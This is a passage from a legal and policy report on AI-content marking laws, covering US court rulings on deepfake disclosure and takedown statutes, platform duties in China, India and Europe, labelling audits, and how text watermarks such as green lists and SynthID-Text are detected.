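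California also argued that AB 2839 did not censor satirists, since they could publish anything with a disclaimer. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, Mendez answered that a disclaimer would "kill the joke" and that the requirement "imposes an undue burden and fails for that reason alone". This goes further than his 2024 order, because a smaller font would fix a label that fills the screen but would not help a parody that stops being funny once a notice explains it. Undue burden is also a ground for rejecting a disclosure under *Zauderer*, so a compulsory label on satire might fail even the most lenient test. Mendez then held that no part of the statute could stand alone, which also ended the rule on spoken notices.

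A district judge's decision does not bind other judges, so its influence depends on how well it persuades them. California appealed in September 2025, but the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute says the briefs deal with AB 2655, the separate law on removing deepfakes from platforms. The Ninth Circuit may therefore never review what Mendez wrote about labels.

### Montana and Minnesota

A judge in Montana has since reached a similar result under a disclosure law. The law required disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Accountability in State Government, an independent political committee, distributed flyers with photographs of candidates altered to include pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained and the state's campaign regulator began to investigate,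 according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*.

On 16 September 2026 Judge Susan Watters found that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored. *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that the decision let the committee run the AI-generated advertisements it had planned for the general election. The decision protected only the committee and its treasurer, so Montana could still enforce the law against everyone else. The ruling shows that a legislature cannot save an election law just by requiring a disclaimer instead of banning the content. But a duty that applies only to negative advertisements is one-sided in the same way that Mendez criticised in AB 2839. A rule for all AI-generated advertisements would avoid that problem.

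Minnesota's law is stricter than either of these, because labelling the content is no defence, yet it remained in force through the 2026 elections. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, sued to block it in September 2024. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for the region, upheld the denial of Franson's request for a preliminary injunction because she had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). That reasoning concerns her delay, so it gives Minnesota little support on the constitutional question.

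X Corp., which runs the platform X, filed its own suit against Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison. The court paused X's constitutional claims until the Kohls appeal ended but let X argue that federal law protected it as a platform, as internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) explains. In December 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino ruled that X lacked standing to make that argument because it had not shown a sufficient stake in the dispute. Minnesota's law punishes only people who intend to injure a candidate or influence an election, and Provinzino found X "agnostic" about why its users post deepfakes, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X amended its complaint, and in September 2026 Ellison asked the judge to dismiss it for much the same reason, as Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing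 To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports.

An AI company challenging a marking duty would have less trouble establishing standing. California's Act applies to providers regardless of their intent, and each day without marks can cost them $5,000. A court would therefore probably reach the free-speech question much sooner than the courts in Minnesota have.

In October 2026, the Eighth Circuit temporarily blocked Minnesota's ban on AI-generated fake nude images after xAI, the maker of Grok, challenged it, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Because the order is temporary and concerns a ban, it settles little about disclosure requirements. It does show that an AI company can persuade judges to suspend a deepfake law even when few people defend the content.

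### The case for hidden marks

Many of Mendez's objections concern parts of AB 2839 that the AI Transparency Act lacks. The Act's duty is based on the content's origin, so it favours no viewpoint and requires no judgement about truth or electoral harm. Hostile viewers cannot sue under the Act. Providers can also tell much more easily whether its main trigger applies than whether content is "materially deceptive".

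Kohls could also publish the Harris video with a hidden mark, and his audience would hear the same jokes without a large disclaimer like those the courts rejected in *NIFLA* and *Kohls*. A platform that used the mark to put an "AI" notice beside the video would reduce this advantage, but the notice could be much smaller than the one AB 2839 required and would not have to cover the picture.

California could use Mendez's reasoning in its defence. He faulted the state for choosing censorship over less restrictive methods, such as labelling and crowdsourced fact-checking. Marks help fact-checkers because a volunteer writing a Community Note could run a suspicious clip through the provider's tool and cite the result. This provides evidence for the counter-speech Mendez preferred and leaves the clip online.

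The most useful precedent so far is a ruling on another California law, AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish general summaries of their training data. xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI) asked a court to suspend the law, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that he considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech because they help the public compare AI models on the market. If they are, a state can argue that a disclosure that a model produced a certain file is commercial speech too.

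A court ruling on pricing notices supports requiring visible AI labels. A New York law requires businesses to tell consumers when they use personal data to set individual prices. The National Retail Federation sued, arguing that the law forced retailers to use specific language, but a judge dismissed the case in October 2025. The judge applied the lenient standard because the notice was "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial speech, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Recent AI Regulatory Developments in the United States*. The retailers have appealed. "Made with AI" is a similar statement about how a business used software, at least when the business puts it on its own product or advertisement.

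### Objections to compulsory marks

A neutral marking rule avoids viewpoint discrimination, but it is still open to FIRE's objection that even metadata is compelled speech. To avoid strict scrutiny, a state would have to show that a mark is commercial speech. The comparison with training-data summaries is imperfect because those summaries inform people who are choosing an AI product. The customer who orders a picture already knows that AI made it, so the mark mostly informs strangers who see the picture later, many of whom are not shopping for anything.

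It is also unclear whether a mark qualifies for the *Zauderer* test. Bernal suggested that AB 2013's summaries might be factual and uncontroversial, but he used the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the law had little to do with misleading advertising. Some judges and businesses would confine *Zauderer* to disclosures that correct deceptive commercial speech. Marks are connected with deception, but usually a user deceives someone with a fake picture, and the provider may have advertised its image generator honestly.

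Under *Central Hudson*, a company could argue that the marking duty covers many harmless pictures and still achieves too little, because California leaves out text and a determined deceiver can remove a mark or use a generator that doesn't add one. The state's best reply is that a provider cannot tell when generating a picture whether it will deceive people, so a narrower duty would not work. A court would want evidence for this, and evidence that marks survive and that people learn something from them.

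Companies could also use legislative documents against the state. In the AB 2013 case, xAI quoted a legislative analysis to suggest that California's aim was to remove certain kinds of bias from AI. Bernal gave this little weight because the words came from a supporter's testimony and the statute did not require removing bias. For SB 1000, however, the committee's own staff described the policy as labelling all AI content "fake". A company could quote that remark to argue that the state wants to discredit AI-generated speech. It should matter more that the hidden mark itself does not contain the word "fake".

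People who use AI to speak anonymously have a separate complaint, that a mark could reveal who they are. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law against anonymous campaign leaflets. California's mark does not name the user, but a provider might be able to match the mark's unique identifier to an account. Someone who publishes an AI-made cartoon of a powerful sheriff could fear that the sheriff's lawyers would ask the provider for their name. The EU's Code does not require such an identifier. California could reduce the risk by dropping it too, but investigators would then find it harder to trace a fraud.

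Whether the user can delete the mark also matters. If the law binds only the provider, an artist who objects to the mark can remove it before publishing, so the state has hardly forced the artist to say anything. If the law also bans removal, the artist must publish the picture with the state's message or not publish it at all. California's new ban on deleting digital watermarks may therefore give users a stronger constitutional claim than the marking duty does.

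### Visible labels

Compulsory visible labels are harder to defend because they change what the audience sees. Since SB 1000 removed the visible-label option, California no longer requires providers to supply a notice like the one Mendez rejected. If a state ordered every image generator to print "AI" across its output, the label would appear on paintings, jokes and campaign posters. Satirists could rely on Mendez's reasoning that a label kills the joke, and the state could not claim that the label left the message unchanged.

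A visible label on paid political advertising has a better chance of surviving in court. In *Citizens United* (2010) the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate political spending but upheld a requirement that political advertisements name their sponsors. It applied a test less demanding than strict scrutiny because such notices do not stop anyone from speaking. California's AB 2355, which makes political committees disclose their use of AI, fits this precedent fairly well. It also avoids the flaw in Montana's law by covering both favourable and hostile advertisements. An opponent could reply that voters need to know who is trying to influence them more than they need to know which software the campaign used.

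The wording of a label also matters. The trade group NetChoice is challenging a California law that will require social media platforms to display mental health warnings, arguing that the law makes them a "mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. Calvert (2026), in *The Right Not to Speak*, agrees that such laws are probably unconstitutional because the warnings express the state's subjective opinion about platforms. A label reading "This content may mislead you" would be closer to those warnings, while "AI-generated" is closer to the price notice in New York because someone can check whether it is true.

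### Hobbyists and software code

A company that sells subscriptions to an image generator clearly has a commercial relationship with its users, but a student who puts a free generator online for fun may not. If the student's system is not a commercial product, there is little argument for applying *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson*, and strict scrutiny becomes much more likely. California's original threshold of one million users would have exempted nearly all such people, but SB 1000 removed it. The change makes it harder for users to avoid marks by choosing a small generator, but it also gives opponents a more sympathetic plaintiff than Google.

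The student could also argue that software is speech. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York agreed that computer code can be speech, but it still upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A marking rule also targets what a program does, but here the state requires the program to produce a statement. The student would therefore have a compelled-speech argument that the publishers of the DVD program lacked.

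A hobbyist's successful challenge would not necessarily bring down the whole AI Transparency Act. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that NetChoice had not met the demanding standard for striking down two parts of California's children's design code on their face, according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026). Someone who challenged the Act on its face would have to weigh the hobbyists and anonymous cartoonists against a vast number of ordinary commercial images. A court seems more likely to protect a particular plaintiff, as Watters did in Montana, and leave the duty in force for commercial providers.

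### Proportionality in Europe

European courts would approach Article 50 differently. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression but permits limits that are clearly set out in law, respect the essence of the right, and are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Judges weigh the burden on the speaker against the benefit to the public. They do not presume that a compelled factual statement is invalid, and they can be lenient without first classifying it as commercial speech.

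This approach favours Article 50 because the article's feasibility limit and lighter rule for satire already reduce the burden on speakers. A satirist could still argue that a particular label was disproportionate, and the court could excuse the satirist from using it without questioning the duty to mark output. An American court that chose strict scrutiny, by contrast, would put the entire rule in doubt.

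### The ruling in *xAI v. Bonta*

The next important decision will probably come from the Ninth Circuit in the AB 2013 case. xAI argued its appeal on 18 November 2026, and the court had not ruled ten days later (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group, supports a relaxed standard for accurate information about commercial products. Legal experts interviewed for Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that a broad ruling could threaten disclosure laws well beyond training data.

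If the Ninth Circuit applies *Zauderer*, commercial providers are unlikely to defeat a hidden-mark requirement. Under *Central Hudson*, the outcome would depend on evidence about how well marks work. Under strict scrutiny, the AI Transparency Act would be at serious risk of being struck down, because opponents could cite the same less restrictive alternatives that Mendez listed. The Ninth Circuit could also avoid choosing a standard, because Bernal only refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continues, and that refusal could be upheld on narrow grounds.

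The federal government could override California's law before the courts rule on it. An executive order directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the plan had stalled by June 2026 because the Commerce Department was late with an evaluation that had to come first. A federal marking duty would face the same First Amendment objections as California's.

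Even a clear win for California over training data would not settle whether a mark under the AI Transparency Act is a fact about the provider's product or an addition to the user's speech. A developer publishes its training-data summary on its own website, while a mark is embedded in a picture that somebody else asked for and may publish as their own work. Only a Ninth Circuit or Supreme Court ruling on the AI Transparency Act itself can settle the question.

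## Takedown orders and platform immunity

Most viewers will learn about a provider's mark only if the platform that carries the content shows it to them. Earlier laws give platforms duties over deceptive content, but usually to delete it rather than to show a mark. Many countries also give platforms a safe harbour, which is immunity from liability under certain conditions. Legislators could adapt either approach to marks by ordering platforms to remove unlabelled AI content or by reserving immunity for platforms that show a label.

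### Who decides, and how fast

Takedown laws differ mainly in who decides that content must go and who can start the process.

| Law | Who decides | Deadline | What is wrong with the content | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2018 | A judge | 48 hours to rule | Obviously false claims, spread on a large scale, that threaten a coming vote | Any proportionate measure that stops the spread |
| Singapore, 2019 | A minister | Set in each order | A false statement of fact, where acting serves the public interest | Correction notice, removal or blocking |
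| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | The platform, after the victim's notice | 48 hours to remove | An intimate image published without consent | Removal, including known identical copies |
| California AB 2655, 2024 | The platform, after any resident's report | 36 hours to reply, 72 hours to act | Materially deceptive election content | Removal or a label |

France's law of 22 December 2018 against the manipulation of information applies in the three months before a national or European election. A prosecutor, candidate, party or anyone else with a legal interest can ask for an urgent order. The Constitutional Council, which reviewed the law before it took effect, allowed such orders only where a claim is obviously false and obviously a danger to the vote. The law does not cover opinions, parodies or simple exaggerations.

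These limits decided an early case. In May 2019 two politicians asked a Paris court to make Twitter remove a post in which the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, said that protesters had attacked a hospital. Protesters had entered the hospital grounds, so the court found the post exaggerated but not obviously false. The politicians had also failed to show that the post spread by artificial or automated means, such as bots or paid promotion. A mark could help expose a deepfake in such a case, because a judge with 48 hours has little time to consult forensic experts. It could not prove that the clip was spread artificially, since voters can share AI-generated clips by hand.

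Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) lets a minister order a post removed or corrected without going to court first. The recipient can ask the minister to withdraw the order and then appeal to the High Court, but normally has to comply in the meantime. A correction direction leaves the post online beside a notice that it contains a falsehood. In November 2019 the author of one post refused to add such a notice, so the government ordered Facebook to show the notice to users in Singapore.

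A correction notice resembles a displayed mark because the content stays up and the platform adds information. But software can read a mark, whereas somebody has to establish the facts before writing a correction, so no ministry could review the output of an image generator this way. The Singapore government's *Tabulation of POFMA Cases and Actions* counts 38 cases between the start of 2020 and March 2023, about one a month, and 21 of those concerned COVID-19. Its totals since 2019 include only five general correction directions, which order companies to carry a correction to the public at large, and five orders to block access to a site.

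Under the U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the removal process starts when the person shown in an intimate image, or someone authorised to act for them, sends the platform a signed notice that identifies the image and states in good faith that it was published without consent. The duty to remove covers both authentic photographs and AI forgeries, so the platform does not have to find out whether the image is real or check for a mark showing that it is AI-generated.

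Prosecutors may have more use for marks. The Act also makes publishing such images a crime, with separate offences for authentic images and "digital forgeries". Someone who threatens to publish a forgery of an adult faces up to 18 months in prison, compared with up to two years if the image is authentic. An intact mark would help show which offence applies. But a visible label added by the generator could also complicate the prosecution. A digital forgery must be indistinguishable from an authentic image to a reasonable person, and a defendant might argue that the label made the difference obvious.

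*First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that James Strahler received 15 years for crimes involving real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against many victims. The Act's maximum is two years for publishing an image of an adult and three for an image of a minor, so the sentence must cover several offences.

The Act's duties for platforms took effect later than its criminal offences. The FTC (2026), the federal consumer-protection regulator, began enforcing these duties on 19 May 2026, a week after its chairman sent reminders to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. Its *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) warns of civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. The FTC also runs a complaints website, which its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still publicising on 23 September.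 The number of notices is unknown. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* points out that the Act does not require transparency reports, so the public depends on platforms to say how many they receive and how many they reject.

Under the Act's safe harbour, a platform that takes down an image in good faith, based on facts that make the unlawful publication apparent, is not liable even if the image turns out to be lawful. Techdirt argues that this encourages platforms to delete posts without investigating. The Act gives the person whose post is removed no right of appeal and sets no penalty for a dishonest notice.

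California's AB 2655, the *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (California Legislature, 2024), let any resident report deceptive election content to platforms with at least a million Californian users. Its author, Assemblymember Marc Berman, called it "a first-in-the-nation solution" when it was signed (Governor of California, 2024). In the 120 days before an election, platforms had to remove reported fakes of candidates and officials that met much the same tests of harm as in AB 2839. They also had to find and remove identical or "substantially similar" copies. They had to label other deceptive election content, and the same kinds of fakes posted earlier in the campaign, as manipulated.

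Unlike AB 2839, AB 2655 exempted satire without requiring a disclaimer. Candidates, officials and public prosecutors could ask a court to order a platform to act, but they could not claim damages. Platforms still carried a considerable burden, because their staff had three days after a report to judge whether a reasonable person would believe a clip was real and whether it would harm someone's electoral prospects. A provider's mark might have prompted staff to look more closely, but they could not have settled either question from the mark.

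### The Section 230 ruling

The main American safe harbour for platforms is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. It also protects services that offer tools for filtering content and overrides inconsistent state laws.

On 5 August 2025 Judge John Mendez, who struck down AB 2839 later that month, ruled that Section 230 barred AB 2655. *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (Spoto, 2025) reports that California had argued that election deepfakes are lies that cause "specific tangible harms" and have no constitutional protection. That argument responds to a free-speech objection, but Section 230 protects a platform even when its user's speech is unlawful. For example, a person defamed on X can sue whoever wrote the post, but a suit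 against X will usually fail.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) forbids California to enforce AB 2655 against X and Rumble, a video platform, but leaves the free-speech claims undecided. Eight days later, the same court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025) recorded California's agreement not to enforce the law against any online service that Section 230 covers, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. The agreement ends if an appeals court vacates the judgment, so California's appeal could make the law enforceable again.

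Mendez found that Section 230 preempts, or overrides, both the duty to label and the duty to remove. "No parts of the statute are severable because the entire statute is preempted," he said, according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025). A state therefore can't assume that a duty will survive Section 230 just because it leaves the content online.

Congress has more freedom than the states, because Section 230's clause overriding state laws does not apply to federal ones. Proskauer's *Take It Down Act Signed into Law* describes an apparent conflict between the TAKE IT DOWN Act and Section 230, since a duty to remove users' images treats the platform as the publisher of those images. It finds the answer more nuanced on a close reading, and notes that Section 230 itself protects good-faith removal of obscene or harassing material. A court would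 probably also give weight to Congress having passed the newer, more specific law knowing the older one existed.

A takedown law for intimate images is also legally safer than one for election content. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal offences involving adults exclude images that are a matter of public concern. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains that speech about public matters generally receives more First Amendment protection than speech about purely private ones. A fake of a candidate in the last week of a campaign concerns a public matter.

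### Removal and generation

A takedown order to a provider cannot stop a picture from circulating once a user has downloaded it. The provider can still delete its own copy, suspend the user's account and refuse similar requests in future. Those steps may be worth requiring because they prevent further images.

Some generators also host what they make, and takedown rules can apply to them as hosts. The FTC warned 12 companies in letters that they appeared to be violating the TAKE IT DOWN Act by offering "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Even if companies responded promptly to every notice, victims would have to keep finding and reporting new images because, as Techdirt notes, a generator can quickly produce many different images of the same person. The Act's rule on copies covers only identical ones.

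AI origin also does not determine whether content is illegal. Every law in the table requires something more, such as falsity, a threat to a vote or a lack of consent. A generated image of a teapot has the same kind of mark as a generated sexual image of a classmate, so a platform that removed everything with a mark would delete a large amount of lawful material. It would also penalise honest users who leave the mark in place, while those who strip it would keep their posts. Conversely, the European Commission's Guidelines state that compliance with the transparency rules does not make an AI system or its output lawful.

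An order to remove only unlabelled AI content depends on the platform knowing which unlabelled content comes from AI. If the platform finds a mark, it can add the label itself instead of deleting the content. Otherwise, it has to rely on a forensic guess or the uploader's word. Human work usually has no mark either, so photographers, writers and musicians could lose genuine posts whenever the guess was wrong. They might be unable to prove they made the work, particularly if their camera or software had never signed it.

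These mistakes may affect some people more than others. In *Who Gets Flagged?*, Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) review research on essays whose writers had used AI only for permitted editing. The AI tool changed more of the text written by non-native English speakers, which left a stronger watermark and made a detector more likely to flag their essays. They also cite a test of audio watermarks in 25 languages, in which detectors wrongly found a watermark in women's speech more often than in men's after certain alterations. Attaching a cautious notice to such content would annoy its author, but deleting it could silence someone during an election.

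Marks can still make an ordinary takedown more effective. California requires providers to include a unique identifier in each mark, so a platform that has removed one fake after a valid notice could search other uploads for the same identifier. This would find copies that differ slightly from the original file, if the mark survived. The platform would use the mark only to locate copies and would still base the decision to remove them on the harm.

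### Platform duties in China and India

China has the most detailed system for platforms. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a compulsory technical standard. Providers must put a visible label on content that could confuse the public, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated and includes the provider's name or code and a reference number. Users who accept responsibility for labelling the content can ask for a version without the visible label, and the provider must then keep a log for at least six months.

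Article 6 of the Measures tells platforms to check each file's metadata and to sort AI content by the strength of the evidence:

- Confirmed: the metadata states that AI generated the content. The platform adds a notice saying so.
- Possible: the platform finds no hidden label, but the uploader declares that the content is AI-generated. The notice says that it may be.
- Suspected: there is no hidden label or declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI. The notice says that the platform suspects AI generation.

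In each case the platform also adds its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata. The scale is sensible because it shows viewers how much the platform knows, and a removal order has no equivalent of "possible". It is odd that an uploader's admission ranks below the metadata, though people can make false declarations, for instance by posting a genuine recording as AI to discredit it.

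The "suspected" category can lead platforms to mislabel human creators' work as AI-generated. The Measures do not require platforms to test how well their detection works in different languages or for different groups, a gap that Nemecek and colleagues also find in the EU's AI Act. The added metadata also creates a privacy problem because it records where a file has been. This could help the authorities trace a post, and the regulator responsible for labelling also supervises online censorship.

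India makes platforms' immunity depend partly on labelling. Section 79 of its Information Technology Act protects platforms from liability for users' posts if they exercise due diligence, and amended rules in force since 20 February 2026 include how platforms handle AI content in that diligence. The rules keep the older test of false appearance, covering audio and visual content that looks real and that people are likely to mistake for a genuine person or event. They exclude routine editing in good faith.

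Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is AI-generated, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the content if it is. A platform that knowingly allows or promotes content in breach of these rules, or fails to act on it, is treated as having failed to exercise due diligence. Services that offer generation tools must label the output and embed permanent metadata where feasible. An October 2025 draft would have required the label to cover at least a tenth of the image, but the government dropped that rule.

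When a platform loses immunity, the penalty depends on the post. The platform could be liable alongside the poster for an unlabelled fake that defames a business, but it faces no liability for an unlabelled fake of a sunset, which gives nobody grounds to sue. This gives platforms more reason to act on harmful content, which a flat fine for each missing label would not do. But platforms can't predict which posts will lead to a lawsuit, and the easiest precaution is to delete anything doubtful.

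The same amendments shorten India's deadlines for removal, which increases that pressure. A platform now has three hours, down from 36, to act on a court order or government notice, and two hours, down from 24, to act on a complaint about intimate images. Three hours is hardly enough to get legal advice, let alone contact the person who posted the content. These deadlines apply whether or not the content is AI-generated.

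### Showing marks in California and Europe

California's rules for platforms do not require them to remove anything. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) applies from 1 January 2027 to social media, file-sharing services, search engines, and messaging services that can reach more than 100 users at once, if they have more than two million monthly users. These platforms must check content for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard and tell users, clearly and conspicuously, whether such data is available. The notice must name the AI system or camera that produced the content and show whether the file has a digital signature. Users must also be able to inspect the full provenance record, either on the platform, through a link or in a downloaded copy.

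Including cameras matters because the same interface can support a real photograph. Under the law, platforms only have to display "system" data about the device or software, which excludes anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular user.

When the standard data is missing, AB 853 does not require platforms to guess whether unmarked content comes from AI. It probably does not require them to read a company's private watermark either, since no watermark standard is widely adopted yet. If a user strips the signed metadata from a fake video but the provider's watermark survives, the platform could lawfully show users nothing about its origin, and the watermark that the EU's Code requires as a backup would go unused.

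A platform can also display a false record in good faith, such as when someone attaches a forged mark to a genuine photograph. AB 853 reduces this risk by requiring a notice only where the data "reliably indicates" AI generation or capture by a camera. But it has no counterpart to the TAKE IT DOWN Act's protection for good-faith removal. Legislators could add a similar protection for platforms that accurately show what a record contains, even if the record later proves false. This safe harbour would reward disclosure without giving platforms a reason to delete lawful posts.

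Under the EU's AI Act, platforms that merely distribute content are not deployers, so they can choose whether to show marks. The European Commission adds that an actor does not become a deployer just by labelling content, which removes one possible reason for platforms not to label it. A broadcaster that shows a deepfake made by a private person may still have to label it under media law or professional codes. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent markings on deepfakes among the possible measures, but it lets each platform choose measures that suit its own risks.

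### How often platforms label marked content

Several large platforms promised years ago to label AI content voluntarily. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested those promises in October 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or about a third. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

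Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports on a second audit, in March 2026, which used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Whether a file was labelled depended on the generator, the platform and even the device used to upload it.

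Much of the failure comes from incompatible metadata, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*. OpenAI and Google put the statement that AI made an image in a signed C2PA record, but they use different versions of the standard. Meta puts it in ordinary photo metadata. LinkedIn reads C2PA records but misses Meta's metadata, while Instagram appears to do the reverse. Pinterest reads both kinds but can't interpret Google's more complex records. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube could read OpenAI's format and labelled all of the OpenAI content.

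The IPTC recommends that generators use both methods. A legal duty to read standard data should also help, because a platform could no longer support only the format its own tools produce. But AB 853 does not specify which versions of a standard a platform must support, so a court might have to decide whether Pinterest's partial reading would be enough.

Technical compatibility alone would not ensure that users see the data. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the C2PA project, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it internally without showing it to users. AB 853 targets that practice. David Evan Harris of CITED told Indicator that the March results confirm that nobody can take the companies' voluntary commitments seriously. Both audits took place before the Californian and European marking duties applied, so they measure voluntary labelling and can't show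 how well compulsory display will work.

### Section 230 and the duty to display

AB 853 is a state law, so platforms may invoke the same federal immunity that defeated AB 2655. AB 2655 also required labels, which makes it harder for California to distinguish the two laws. A platform could argue that AB 853 makes it inspect every upload and publish a notice beside its users' posts, and that both are a publisher's functions.

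California has good answers to a Section 230 challenge to AB 853. The law requires a platform only to pass on a record already in the file, whereas AB 2655's label required it to decide that a post was deceptive. AB 853 also doesn't make the platform liable for what the post says. The Ninth Circuit used similar reasoning in 2019 when it upheld a Santa Monica rule that stopped rental websites from taking bookings for unlicensed homes. It held that Section 230 did not apply because the rule did not require the websites to monitor or remove their users' listings. AB 853 is a harder case because it does require some monitoring, but software can do the checking without judging the content.

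The ban on stripping provenance data may be the easiest duty to defend, because the platform's own software removes the data. A platform could argue that deciding which parts of a user's file to keep is ordinary editing. That argument seems weaker when the platform discards a technical record that it never meant to publish or suppress.

A ruling in August 2026 makes it riskier for platforms to wait to be sued. The Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's attempt to use Section 230 to stop a trial over features that allegedly harm children, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026). The court held that a company can't immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it immunity. The EFF criticises the decision in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) because services may now have to fight long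 and costly cases before an appeals court considers their defence. X and Rumble avoided that problem by challenging AB 2655 themselves, and a platform that objects to AB 853 could try the same before California enforces it.

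## How reliably marks can be detected

When a platform tells viewers that AI made a video, it relies on a detector that can miss a mark, so that a fake passes as ordinary footage, or report a mark in a genuine recording. A detector's false-positive rate is the share of unmarked content that it wrongly reports as marked. A company can usually miss fewer marks by accepting weaker evidence, but it will then get more false positives. Neither Article 50 nor the California AI Transparency Act limits either error, although a court applying *Central Hudson* to a marking duty would want evidence on both.

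### Green lists

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. After "The weather today was cold and", the model might choose "grey" or "overcast". A text watermark leaves its pattern in choices like this one, where few readers would care which word appears.

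A well-known early method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, repeats the same steps for every token, as Souverain explains:

1. The system uses the preceding token and a secret rule, or key, to start a random-number generator.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
3. The system adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws the next token as usual.

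A bonus of 2 would raise a green word's chance against an equally likely red word from 50% to about 88%. But the watermark is very weak in predictable text. If the model gave a red word a 99.9% chance, that word would still be chosen more than 99% of the time, even with the bonus on every other word.

A detector with the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the prompt or the model. If half the vocabulary is green, a writer who doesn't know the key will use about 100 green tokens in a passage of 200, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7. If the detector counts 130, the excess in standard deviations is z = (130 − 100)/√50 ≈ 4.2. Unmarked text would score that high by chance only once or twice in 100,000 passages.

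A shorter passage gives much weaker evidence. If 13 of 20 tokens are green, the proportion is the same but z is only 1.3, and about 13% of unmarked passages would have at least that many by chance. The arithmetic also treats every token as a separate coin toss, which is wrong for text that repeats the same phrases.

Because the bonus changes the model's probabilities, it can also change the quality of the writing. Researchers have measured a modest effect on prose. Nemecek and colleagues' paper on text watermarks reviews research in which a watermark of this type, applied to every token of computer code, reduced the share of programs that worked. Many of the complaints about Claude's watermark assumed a similar loss of quality, but Claude uses a different method.

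### Tournament sampling

Google DeepMind published that method, SynthID-Text, in 2024, and Google uses it in its Gemini chatbot. It changes how the system makes the random draw instead of adding a bonus. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi in place of dice. The players notice no difference, but someone who knows pi could later work out where the moves came from.

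At each step, SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities, so a likely word may fill several places. A secret key and the preceding tokens determine a score for each candidate, which looks random to anyone without the key. The candidates then go through a knockout tournament in which the higher score wins each match, and the overall winner becomes the next token. More rounds favour high-scoring tokens more strongly. To check a passage, the detector recalculates the scores of its tokens and averages them.

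In a simple case, two different words compete in a single match, and each has an equal chance of scoring 0 or 1. The winner scores 1 unless both words scored 0, so winners score 1 three-quarters of the time, compared with half the time for words in unmarked text. But if the model gives one word such a high probability that it fills both places, the match can't affect which word is chosen and so adds no detectable mark.

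In the setting that providers report using, the method does not favour any word when averaged over all possible keys, so a single answer should be as good as an unmarked one. This guarantee does not extend to a series of answers, because a fixed key makes answers to the same prompt more alike. Developers can reduce this effect by varying the starting point of the random draws. SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting that is easier to detect but alters the model's probabilities.

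### Tests on two open-weight models

Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 open-ended prompts, they generated a marked answer, an unmarked answer from the same random starting point, and a second unmarked answer from a different starting point. The second unmarked answer served as a control, since two unmarked answers to the same prompt also differ.

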